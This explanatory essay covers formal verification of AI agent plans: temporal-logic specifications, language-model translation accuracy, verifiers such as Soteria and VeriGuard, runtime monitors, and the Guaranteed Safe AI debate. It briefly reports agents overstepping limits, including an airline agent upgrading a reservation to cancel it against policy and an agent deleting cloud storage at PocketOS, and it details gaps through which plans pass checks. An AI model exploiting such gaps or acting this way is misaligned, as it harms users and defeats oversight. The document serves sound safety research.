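A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. For a plan that has not run yet, the trace is the one the action model predicts.

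Let d be true at any step where the agent deletes the backup, and v at any step where it verifies a copy. The administrator's rule is then

¬d W v.

There is no deletion until a verification has happened, and if no verification ever happens, there is no deletion at all. Other requirements demand that something does happen, such as "read back every file you write". If w marks a write and r a read, this becomes

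G(w → F r).

The agent can break the backup rule at a single step, and no later action can repair the violation. A violation of the read-back rule is certain only when the run ends, because until then the agent could still read the file. A plan whose last action is a write therefore always breaks the read-back rule.

Formulas taken from the older logic of infinite traces can be impossible to satisfy on finite ones. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example p ∧ G(p → (X ¬p ∧ X X p)), which on an infinite trace means that p holds at every other step. No finite trace satisfies it, because each step where p holds requires another two steps later. An administrator who used it for "send a status message at every other step" would reject every plan.

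More often, a formula follows the grammar, looks sensible and has the wrong meaning. Someone in a hurry might translate the backup rule as

F v ∧ F d,

which requires both a verification and a deletion but leaves out their order.

| What the agent does | ¬d W v (correct) | F v ∧ F d | ¬d U v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies a copy, then deletes the backup | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deletes the backup, then tries to verify a copy | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
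| Clears the cache, compresses the logs, moves the archive | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

So the hasty formula allows the accident and forbids the safe three-step plan. The last column shows a subtler mistake. The ordinary "until" requires the verification to happen eventually, so it also forbids a plan that leaves the backups alone. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), which presents an early system for constraining robots, uses this operator to translate "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". Under a strict reading, a robot that touches neither the pie nor the fish breaks the rule.

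### What order alone misses

The letters d and v don't record which backup the agent deleted or which copy it verified. An agent that verifies a copy of Monday's backup and then deletes Tuesday's satisfies ¬d W v. The rule has to match the arguments of the two calls:

for every backup b: ¬delete(b) W verify(b).

If the administrator knows all the backups in advance, one formula per backup is enough. If the agent discovers or creates files as it works, the checker needs a logic that ranges over objects nobody had listed when the rule was written. The read-back rule has the same gap, since a single read after a hundred writes satisfies G(w → F r).

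Matching arguments still doesn't establish where a value came from. Suppose the agent verifies a copy by comparing two checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. If it computes both from the original, they will match even when the copy is empty, and the calls will still have the right names, arguments and order. Likewise, whether a plan follows the rule "send the report only to the address the customer gave us" depends on whether the address came from the customer's record or from a web page the agent read. A formula can express such a rule only by referring to labels in the trace that record each value's origin.

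Some facts never appear in a plan. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested household robots against rules of both kinds. A checker can confirm from the plan that the robot will turn the oven off after turning it on, but not that the paper towels will stay away from the oven, because the plan doesn't record where the towels are. Checking a deadline such as "within ten minutes" requires a logic with clock times and an action model that includes each action's duration.

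Someone also has to decide which tool calls make each letter in a formula true. A formula about "destructive actions" would have covered the deletion at PocketOS only if its author had counted the call that deletes cloud storage as destructive.

### How well language models translate

Few administrators can write temporal logic, so a language model is the obvious choice for translating their requirements. Early results were poor. Dantas and colleagues cite a test on Planetarium, a benchmark for turning plain descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. GPT-4o wrote valid syntax 96.1% of the time but got the meaning right only 24.8% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

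The strongest models have since almost closed that gap. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave three models about 60 problems from Planetarium and a related source, and let each model revise its answer up to twice (*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*). In other 2026 tests, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood used goals that video game testers had written informally (*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*), and Zhan and colleagues used safety rules for household robots. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models five attempts at each of 15 requirements from real software documents (*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*).

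| Test | Material | Translations with the correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa and colleagues | Planetarium problems | Claude Opus 4.7 100%, GPT-5.5 93–98%, GPT-4.1-mini 27–42% |
| Balyo and colleagues | Game testers' goals | 92–96% across six models |
| Zhan and colleagues | Household safety rules | DeepSeek-V3.1 85%, Claude Sonnet 4 82%, GPT-5 51% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Software requirements | GPT-5.2 83%, Gemini 3 Pro 81%, Claude Opus 4.5 75% |

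The Planetarium result is narrower than it looks, because the benchmark supplies the action model and covers only three classical domains (*PDDLCoder*, 2026). The small model's score also matters, because a company that translates thousands of rules may well choose a cheap model.

The models did worse on requirements than on goals, as expected, since a goal describes one state and a requirement constrains a whole sequence. This comparison is rough because the tests used different models. Two of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements were much harder than the rest, and both resemble the limits people set for agents.

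One of them permits a manual override except under two special conditions. The models got it right in 17% of attempts. A typical wrong answer was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a means that automatic control is active, e and h are the special conditions, and p means that the override is permitted. The formula permits the override when neither condition holds. It contains nothing about what happens when one of them does hold, so a system that allows the override at exactly the wrong time still satisfies it. "You may delete caches, except while a backup is running" invites the same mistake. The part that protects the backup is G(backup running → ¬delete cache), and a translation that only grants the permission leaves it out.

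Under the other hard requirement, the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. The models were right in 27% of attempts. They usually failed because they wrote a rule for the speaker or for the listeners but not for both. This is the same problem of matching arguments, with people instead of files. Two requirements are a small sample, but permissions with exceptions and rules about who may do what are common in company policies.

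A formula can also pass every automatic sanity check and still be wrong. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained an older, smaller model to write formulas and rejected any formula that no trace could satisfy or that every trace satisfied. In the end, 86% of the model's formulas passed these checks, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference formula. The hastily written backup formula, F v ∧ F d, would also have passed.

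### Ambiguous sentences and clarifying questions

Some of these errors come from ambiguity in the English. Saha and colleagues found many sentences like "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" in benchmarks that earlier researchers had used. A strict reading forbids the robot from visiting B before A, while a loose reading allows it. Two of the benchmarks consistently counted the loose reading as correct.

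The loose reading would be dangerous for the backups. It turns "First verify a copy, then delete the backup" into F(v ∧ F d), which an agent can satisfy by deleting, verifying and deleting again. A model trained on those benchmarks would learn to default to this reading. When Saha and colleagues removed the sentences on which the readings diverge, the accuracy of ordinary prompting rose from 77% to 97% on one benchmark and from 86% to 93% on the other. Much of the apparent error was therefore disagreement over what the sentences meant, which a better translator can't settle from the sentence alone. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification (2025)* reaches the same conclusion about aerospace requirements that omit when an action should happen, a gap that models tend to fill with a loose "eventually".

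The system can instead ask the user to clarify a requirement. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses one trained detector for missing information, such as "soon" without a number, and another for sentences with two plausible readings. When either finds a problem, a language model asks the user about it and rewrites the requirement with the answer. The resulting formulas were 13 to 14 percentage points more accurate than those from the best earlier method, and in a human evaluation the process cleared up 94% of the defective requirements.

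Even a clear sentence can lead to a wrong formula, though, and the worked example from Fang and colleagues appears to contain one. After two questions, the requirement is that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x₂ must decrease by 0.5 during the 30 seconds after x₁ first does so. The resulting formula is

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5),

where the brackets give times in seconds. By their own definition of G, the interval [0,30] counts from the start of the recording, not from the moment x₁ exceeds 0.2. The user answered a question about exactly this point, and the answer never reached the formula. The formula also requires x₂ to be below 0.5, which is different from falling by 0.5.

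### Redundant checks

When there is no correct formula to compare against, a system can translate a rule more than once and check whether the results agree. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a round trip in which a model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and translates that English into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model guesses which of the three steps went wrong and repairs it.

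In tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, the two formulas initially agreed for 45–67% of the rules, and for 79–95% after repair. Agreement is good evidence of a faithful translation, but about 16% of the agreeing rules still seemed to have drifted from the original text, according to a separate and rather noisy language model. The method also cannot detect details lost in the first translation, and repair doesn't change this. If the administrator's rule requires a verified copy *on a different disk* and the first translation drops those last words, the English version made from that formula will omit them too, so the second formula will match the first.

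Saha and colleagues avoid this dependence by having four generators translate the original sentence separately. They convert each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a trace and accepts or rejects it, and find traces that some automata accept and others reject. For the backup rule, one such trace would be "delete, then verify". Model judges decide whether that trace obeys the English sentence, and the generators revise their formulas accordingly. Judging one trace is easier than writing a complete formula. On the two benchmarks without ambiguous sentences, accuracy rose from 93% to 96% and from 97% to 100%.

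Real rules are much longer, with sections of the Virginia driving code averaging 273 words, compared with nine in one of the benchmarks. The four generators started with equivalent formulas for only 25% of these sections, against 87% on the benchmark. After revision, they converged on a formula for nearly all the sections. To test the formulas, reviewers looked at the shortest trace that each one forbids and judged whether it broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 formulas (84%). Every correct formula passes this test, but a wrong one may also pass, so the share of correct formulas is probably lower than 84%.

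In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin use one copy of Claude Sonnet 4 to write a farm robot's plan and another to write the requirement as a formula without seeing the plan. GPT-5 judges sample traces that satisfy the formula, and then a checker compares the plan with the formula. The system produced what the user wanted in 63 of 70 attempts.

One farmer asked for 300 feet of planting in a field about 285 feet long, and the robot would have driven off the end. The system's logic lacks the "always" operator that would naturally express "never leave the field". More importantly, both copies of Claude worked from the farmer's request, which didn't mention the boundary. Separate translators catch each other's mistakes, but they all lack any information the principal left out.

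A person can catch some of what the models miss. Yang and colleagues rely on an expert to approve each formula, because checking a formula is easier than writing one. People without that training need the formula in another form. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, gave reviewers a readable summary of exactly which requests a cloud access policy allows. Accuracy on the hardest part of the task, reviewing a policy change, rose from 39% to 93%. Asking another model to compare the text and the translation is cheaper but less reliable. In a small audit by Rosa and colleagues, a model critic agreed with human judgment in 13 of 24 cases, about the rate expected by chance, although the critic was GPT-4.1-mini, a weak model. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes a trade-off between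 solvers, which give rigorous answers about part of the meaning, and model judges, which can consider all of it but offer no guarantee.

### Ethical principles as tests of a plan

All the requirements so far concern particular events. A principal might also want the plan to be ethically acceptable, which sounds impossible to formalise. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) showed that several well-known ethical principles become precise tests once someone assigns a value to every action and every fact, negative for bad ones and positive for good ones. In outline, a plan that ends in state sₙ passes

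- the deontological test if none of its actions is bad in itself, whatever the consequences
- the utilitarian test if the agent could not have reached any state with a higher total value than sₙ
- the do-no-harm test if every bad fact in sₙ would still be there had the agent left out any of its actions, singly or in combination
- the double-effect test if no action is bad in itself, the agent aims at something good and at nothing bad, no bad fact is a means to the goal, and the total value of sₙ is positive.

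The trolley problem shows how they differ. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the agent can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In this example, each survivor counts as +1, each death counts as −1, and pulling the lever is neutral in itself.

| Test | May the agent pull the lever? | Cost of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Yes, since pulling a lever is not bad in itself | One pass through the plan |
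| Utilitarian | Yes, since +4 is the best reachable total | As hard as planning itself (PSPACE-complete) |
| Do no harm | No, since the one person would otherwise have lived | Exponential in the worst case, as far as anyone knows (co-NP-complete) |
| Double effect | Yes, since the death is not what saves the five | The same as do no harm |

If the agent could stop the trolley only by using the one person's body as an obstacle, the death would be a means to an end, so the plan would fail the double-effect test too. Doing nothing passes the deontological and do-no-harm tests but fails the utilitarian one.

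The amount of computation each test needs depends on what it compares. The utilitarian test has to consider every state the agent could have reached, including through plans nobody proposed. The do-no-harm test has to consider combinations of actions because harm can have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a plan deletes the backups and later reformats the disk they were on. Leaving out either action alone would not save the backups, so a test of single actions would find that neither caused the loss. A plan with 20 actions has about a million combinations to leave out. The checker can reject the plan as soon as it finds one combination whose removal prevents the harm, but it may have to rule out every combination before it can approve the plan.

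For most office tasks, assigning values to outcomes and choosing a test are bigger obstacles than the computation. The do-no-harm test protects the backups only if someone has given their loss a negative value, so the argument from omission applies to these tests as to any other goal. An administrator still has to choose which test to use, and that choice can't be made by calculation. The do-no-harm test rejects any plan that inconveniences a colleague, if that inconvenience counts as bad, while the utilitarian test accepts the same plan if it leads to the best total.

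### Written constitutions and model specifications

AI companies mostly state their requirements in prose. Apart from a few hard constraints, Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally favours good judgment over strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and easier to check, but argues that they often fail to anticipate situations and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. It also tells agents to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and to control and communicate their side effects.

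Unlike a formula, which applies only to events that its author described in advance, these documents can cover actions taken with tools that didn't exist when they were written. Anthropic's text asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, since that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. This would have covered the storage deletion at PocketOS, which the project's rule about *git* commands did not. But the agent that deleted the storage ran on a Claude model, so a requirement can apply to an action without preventing it.

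Anthropic also could not have proved beforehand that the model would comply. A proof needs a φ that is true or false of each trace, and careful readers can disagree about whether a given pause was "worth the cost". Some requirements depend on things that aren't in the trace. For example, a false report that the backups are safe is a lie only if the agent believed they weren't, and the trace contains only the report. The document also works mainly by shaping the model during training, and no program compares each action with the text. Even if φ were perfectly precise, a proof would still have to deal with the fact that the model samples its actions.

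Part of such a document can still become a formula. "Get confirmation before anything destructive" might be written as

for every action x: (¬do(x) W confirm(x)) if x is destructive.

The order and the matching of arguments are now exact, and only the word "destructive" needs judgment. *SCOPE* (2026) builds a system on this division. It translates a prose policy into a Python program that combines a language model's answers to smaller questions. The program applies every clause it contains, but the verdict can still be wrong if the translation missed a clause or the model wrongly answers a question that affects it. If a verdict depends on ten questions and the model has an independent 98% chance of answering each correctly, all ten answers will be right in about 82% of cases.

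## Checking a plan by proof before it runs

Once a requirement is written as a formula, a program can test a plan against it before the agent acts. This is simple for a fixed list of actions. The checker uses the action model to predict the state after each action, confirms that every precondition holds, and tracks whether the requirement is met. If every action has exactly one possible result, the plan has only one predicted trace, and simulating it proves whether the plan meets the requirement, as long as the action model is right.

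Suppose the server agent plans to copy the backups to a second disk, verify the copy and delete the originals. The requirement is ¬d W v, which forbids any deletion before a verification.

| Step | Space freed | Status of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 GB | No verification yet |
| Copy the backups | 0 GB | No verification yet |
| Verify the copy | 0 GB | Deletion allowed |
| Delete the originals | 250 GB | Deletion allowed |

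If the agent had put the deletion before the verification, the checker would have rejected the plan at that step. The work of checking grows only in proportion to the plan's length and the number of requirements.

### Plans with branches

A verification can fail, so a better plan branches. It deletes the originals if the copy matches, and otherwise keeps them and reports the problem. This plan is safe only if every trace it can produce meets the requirement. The standard way to establish this is model checking, which explores every state the plan can reach and either confirms that the formula holds on every path or produces a path on which it fails.

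*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies a simple form of model checking to workflow graphs, in which a developer fixes in advance which steps can follow which. Its checker pairs each position in the graph with the current status of the rule and examines each pair at most once, so its work is limited by the number of pairs rather than the number of paths. The thirty-step plan with more than a billion paths, for example, has only 31 positions, counting the end, if both results of each step lead to the same next step. With three statuses for the rule (no verification yet, deletion allowed, rule broken), the checker examines at most 93 pairs.

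This saving disappears when later steps depend on earlier results. If the last step uses all thirty results, the checker may again have to distinguish more than a billion combinations, because n independent yes-or-no facts give 2ⁿ states. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) checks robot programs against a model with one state for every combination of the facts the robot can sense. Any state can follow any other, so ten facts give 1,024 states and more than a million transitions. Allowing every transition lets the check cover surroundings that change unpredictably, but it can also lead the checker to reject plans that would be safe in practice.

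Many checkers avoid listing states one by one. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, describe bounded model checking, which turns the search for a violation into a single logical formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬φ(s₀, …, sₖ).

Init(s₀) means that s₀ is a possible starting state, Trans(s₀, s₁) means that some action leads from s₀ to s₁, and the last part means that the path breaks the requirement φ. A solver searches for states that make the whole formula true. If it finds them, they form a path of k steps that breaks the requirement, and the planner can use this path to repair the plan. If none exist, no path of that length breaks the requirement. The formula grows only in proportion to k, but solving it can still take exponential time in the worst case. The check also doesn't cover longer paths, which matters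 for an agent that may keep working indefinitely.

### Three questions of increasing difficulty

Checking a plan is much easier than finding a safe one, and no general method can check every program.

| Question | Example on the server | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Is this plan safe? | Do the three reversible actions keep the backups? | One pass for a fixed plan, exponential for a plan with branches |
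| Does any safe plan exist? | Can the agent free 200 GB and keep the backups? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is this program safe? | Will this clean-up script ever delete the backups? | No method answers correctly for every program |

After the one-step deletion is rejected, the administrator still doesn't know whether a safe plan exists. A planner has to search for one among plans that nobody has proposed. The server has only sixteen combinations of actions to check, but in general the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but, as far as anyone knows, takes exponential time in the worst case. Even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, moving twenty disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

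For arbitrary programs, no method, however fast, can identify every unsafe program without also rejecting some safe ones. If we take any program that never touches the backups and add a last line that deletes them, the new program is unsafe exactly when the original eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

Practical systems therefore restrict what a plan may contain, or stop when a proof takes too long. A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe plan, and complete if it approves every safe one. Dantas and colleagues found no approach in their survey that is sound, complete and scalable at once. For an agent with access to the only backups, it makes sense to sacrifice completeness, because approving an unsafe plan can lose the data, which is worse than the time wasted by rejecting a safe one.

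### An airline plan with a missing check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete recent example of this approach. In its system, Soteria, a language model writes its plan in a small programming language. The plan is a graph of steps. Each step can call a tool, and conditions called guards determine which step comes next. Plans can't loop back to an earlier step, but they can repeat an action for each item in a list.

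In their main example, a customer of an airline wants to cancel a reservation. In a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent must first check that the customer hasn't already flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model writes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, stop without cancelling.
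4. Cancel the reservation.

Soteria works out what must be true at each step, whatever the tools return. After the lookup, it knows only what the lookup tool guarantees about its result. After the calculation, it also knows that the variable hrs contains the booking's age. At step 4 it knows that hrs ≤ 24, because the plan can't reach that step otherwise. When two routes lead to the same step, Soteria keeps only what holds on one route or the other. It then makes three checks with Dafny, an automatic program verifier:

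- **Tool contracts.** A contract is a tool's precondition and postcondition. The facts known at each step must imply the precondition of the tool that the step calls.
- **Progress.** Every step must be reachable, and at least one way forward must always be open. The guards "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case. If the plan had used "less than 24" and "more than 24", it would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old.
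- **Policy.** Every rule must hold wherever the plan can end.

The cancellation plan passes the progress check but fails the policy check. The rule about flown flights is

for every cancellation c, there is an earlier check c′ such that c′ concerns the same reservation and its result is "not flown".

To test this, the verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls on each path. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains one cancellation and no check, so the plan breaks the rule. A plan that included the check but ignored its result would fail too, because the verifier couldn't prove that the result was "not flown". Soteria reports the broken rule to the model, which can revise its plan up to eight times. Without the verifier, the plan would have run without errors, because the airline's cancellation tool doesn't enforce the policy itself.

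The log also records which tools contributed to each value, so Soteria can check rules such as "the refund amount must come from the reservation". But all calls to the same tool share one label. Suppose a plan looks up two reservations and refunds the first using the price of the second. This plan appears to pass under the published rules, because the agent did look up the right reservation and the amount did come from a lookup.

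### Verifying sub-plans separately

Soteria limits the work of verifying long plans by verifying common procedures, such as cancellations and refunds, once in advance. Each of these sub-plans has its own contract. For example, the contract for cancelling requires a valid reservation number and guarantees that the reservation ends up either cancelled or unchanged. A larger plan can then call the sub-plan like a tool. The verifier checks that the contract's requirements hold at that point and assumes its guarantees afterwards, without re-examining the steps inside.

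Contracts can catch some of the conflicts that arise when an agent divides a task, such as when two agents each delete the backups on one disk because the other disk still holds a copy. Suppose each deletion is a sub-plan whose contract requires a copy on the other disk. If the first contract records that its own disk no longer holds a copy, the second contract's requirement fails and the verifier rejects the combination. If the first contract records only the extra free space, the verifier still treats the copy as present and approves both deletions, so both copies are lost.

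Yang and colleagues present a theorem that verified plans remain safe when an agent runs them one after another, provided that moving from one plan to the next never breaks the rule. But this condition isn't enough for rules that depend on the whole history. For example, two plans that each delete one backup both obey the rule "delete at most one backup", and nothing happens in the transition between them, yet together they delete two. The proof assumes that the second plan starts with an empty history. Soteria avoids this problem only if the contracts pass on the relevant history, such as the number of deletions so far.

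Sub-plans made proofs easier to obtain. In a test on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything out. Sub-plans also raised the share that passed on the first attempt from 23% to 49%.

### What the proofs contributed

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks involving airline reservations, retail orders, and longer jobs with files and documents from the Toolathlon benchmark. They also ran the same models with four alternatives: no safeguard, a language model judging each action, and each of two monitors that check actions against rules. The table gives Soteria's safe success rate, with the best alternative's rate in brackets.

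| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60% (50%) | 35% (20%) | 12% (2%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% (36%) | 46% (39%) | 16% (2%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% (30%) | 56% (32%) | 9% (5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% (56%) | 90% (47%) | 19% (12%) |

Soteria's conformance was 100% throughout, while no alternative exceeded 93%. However, Soteria also includes a runtime monitor that blocks any call that would break one of the formulas, and the same formulas define what counts as a violation. The perfect score therefore shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture the policies.

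He and his colleagues prepared those 98 formulas themselves, with help from a language model, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. They also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. This is a reasonable way to build a product, but it makes the test less independent. A stronger test would finalize the formulas before trying them on new tasks, and have someone else judge violations using the written policy.

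An example from He and colleagues suggests that gaps remain. An airline agent without safeguards upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. They describe this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but their published formulas for cancellations and changes seem to allow it, as long as the agent looks up the upgraded reservation and checks for flown flights before cancelling. A plan with this workaround could therefore pass verification.

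The higher success rates are harder to dismiss, though they have different causes. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered all the information for a retail request and then transferred the customer to a human instead of completing it. A plan that specified the final action solved this, and that benefit of planning doesn't depend on a proof. On Toolathlon, Opus finished fewer tasks with Soteria (19%) than without safeguards (30%, including tasks where it broke a rule). In an airline test with GPT-5.4-mini and only three attempts at repairing each plan, Soteria averaged 51% over five runs, compared with 48% for the better rule-based monitor, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

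To separate the effects of Soteria's parts, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the 50 airline tasks, using two of the models.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans too | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the runtime monitor too | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

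Verification alone cut violations from 13 to 10 and from 27 to 24, differences small enough to be chance. The monitor removed all the remaining violations. Verification may have done so little because Soteria falls back on a partly verified plan when its repairs fail, or because the language model that carries out the plan can depart from it. The second reason is probably more important. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification in the separate test, yet GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 10 of the 50 tasks before the monitor was added.

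The experiment has no version with the monitor and an unverified plan, so it can't show how much the proofs add once a monitor is present. Proofs should help most with requirements for future actions, such as the read-back rule, because a verifier, unlike a monitor, can reject a plan before it runs if the plan writes a file and never reads it back. Proofs could also matter more if the system allowed only the steps in the verified plan. Soteria has a strict mode that does this, but the main results come from the version that lets the agent deviate from the plan.

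### Proofs about models, policies and workflows

Ramani and colleagues have a language model translate both the plan and the action model into the input language of a model checker. On a simplified benchmark of valid and invalid plans, GPT-5's translations led to the right verdict in 95.9% of the cases where the checker could read them. The checker couldn't read the translation in 6.9% of cases, and counting those as failures lowers accuracy to about 89%. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, without a model checker, it was right in 99.6% of cases.

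The model checker doesn't make such mistakes, so the errors come from the translation. Most of them were rejections of valid plans, which are safer than approvals of invalid ones. The checker rejected about 7% of the valid plans, but 99.4% of the plans it approved were valid. The test covered only whether plans reached their goals on short, fully described problems. A strong model seems able to judge such plans without the checker, but its verdict comes with no guarantee, and longer plans with many interacting rules may be harder to judge directly.

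*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies proof to the function that decides whether to allow an action, rather than to the plan. The system writes this function, proves that it satisfies a formal contract, and then uses it to check each action as the agent works. On the server, the system might prove that the function always returns "no" when the number of verified copies is zero. This proof holds for any plan, including one that changes halfway. But a language model supplies the function's inputs, so if the model reports one verified copy when there are none, the function will apply the rule correctly to the wrong number.

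In tests against four kinds of attack, VeriGuard reduced the attackers' success rate to 0%. So did a simpler safeguard that asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy. But agents completed more of their original tasks with VeriGuard (57–85% across four models) than with the simpler safeguard (40–68%). The proofs may not explain the drop in successful attacks, since Miculicich and colleagues' breakdown suggests that the success rate had already reached 0% before they added formal verification.

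Agentproof needs much less computation because it examines only the structure of a workflow. It can find a step with no way forward, or a route to a sensitive tool that bypasses human approval. In one example, a developer forgot to connect the step that drafts a reply to the step that sends it, so ordinary emails would silently get stuck. Agentproof's structural checks take about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps. Xavier and colleagues tested it on 18 small workflows and found that 5 had structural faults and 10 had no human approval step. They built these workflows themselves to include typical faults, so the figures don't indicate how common these are in practice.

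The method has weaknesses that speed doesn't fix. For workflows in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, Agentproof recognises an approval step by the word "human" in its name. And one of the sample policies, which is supposed to require approval for deploying software, is

deploy → F approve.

This requires approval after the deployment. A workflow that deploys first and asks later satisfies it, and Agentproof would correctly prove that it does.

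### When the action model is wrong

Even with the right formula, a proof applies only to the world the action model describes. Soteria's proofs assume that each tool behaves as its contract specifies. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its contract, Soteria stops the task, but only after the call has run. Soteria also can't detect effects that the contract leaves out, such as the failure of the nightly billing job after the agent moves the archive.

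Other people and processes can also change the world between two steps. Suppose the airline agent checks a reservation one minute before take-off, learns that the customer hasn't flown, and cancels two minutes later. The trace satisfies the rule because the check came first and was correct at the time, but the customer is in the air when the agent cancels. A more accurate model would allow flights to depart between any two steps. The verifier could then reject the plan unless the airline offered a tool that checks and cancels in a single operation.

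### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) makes such models the basis of a much more ambitious proposal, that advanced AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee requires a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen; and a verifier, which shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the model. For an agent, the world model is an action model that covers everything relevant to safety, including other people and chance events.

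Critics sometimes describe this as a promise that nothing will ever go wrong. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can itself be a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of breaking the specification is at most ε in any world the model allows, and let δ be the probability that the real world isn't one of them. Then

P(violation) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the overall bound is still about 1%. A better proof can reduce ε, but it gives no information about δ. Most of the debate is about whether anyone can make δ small.

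Nora Ammann, who now directs a research programme based on the proposal, answers this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that no model represents the world perfectly, but argues that an incomplete model can still be true. Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not its exact value. On the server, a cautious model might include the rule that moving the archive could stop any job that has read it in the past year. Even if the model doesn't describe the billing job, a planner using it can't prove that billing will continue after the move, so the planner has to find another plan or ask the administrator.

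This reduces δ, but the planner will also reject more harmless plans. At the extreme, a model in which any action might have any effect is certainly true, but nobody can use it to prove a plan safe. So the proposal depends on whether a model can be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to prove plans safe. This seems achievable for an airline's database, where a handful of documented tools make all the changes, but it is much less clear for an agent that negotiates with customers by email.

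Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an offer to co-author the proposal, calls the idea of useful models of this kind "risible" outside narrow, well-understood settings. He complains that advocates consider only such settings when arguing that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. Another commenter, with a background in program synthesis, asks how anyone would build a cautious but useful model of human psychology, or write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. Nobody in the discussion gives a concrete answer. If the server agent emails a colleague to ask if it can move the archive, what the colleague already knows and will infer from the message determines whether it is misleading.

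Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replies that the verifier doesn't have to understand everything. He proposes gatekeepers, which are simple programs between an AI system and anything dangerous. The system has to submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. The AI can do the hard work of finding the proof, because checking one is simple and takes little computation. For machines that make DNA, the gatekeeper would only confirm that a sequence is on a list approved by a safety board, so it wouldn't have to predict which sequences are harmful. The equivalent on the server is a list of files that the agent may delete. Such lists avoid most of the modelling problem, but people have to decide in advance what is safe, and lists don't help with actions that are too varied to list.

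Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even with a guarantee, because a monitor can detect when observations no longer fit the model that the guarantee depends on. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far in also objecting that monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. Ammann's summary includes such a monitor and a trusted backup system that can take over. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further by proposing that agents learn models with measurable errors and correct them from experience. That should work best for situations an agent meets often, and much less well for rare disasters. Hatfield-Dodds is right, however, that the word "guaranteed" promises too much. One commenter who works on the approach calls the name a misnomer if proofs are only one of several layers of protection.

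He also complained that the field had no demonstrations. Other commenters thought this unfair because the proposal was then less than a year old. Soteria now provides a small demonstration, though without a quantitative bound on risk. It supports his view that the method suits closed domains, because its proofs cover a fixed set of tools with written contracts, and a person still had to validate the formulas.

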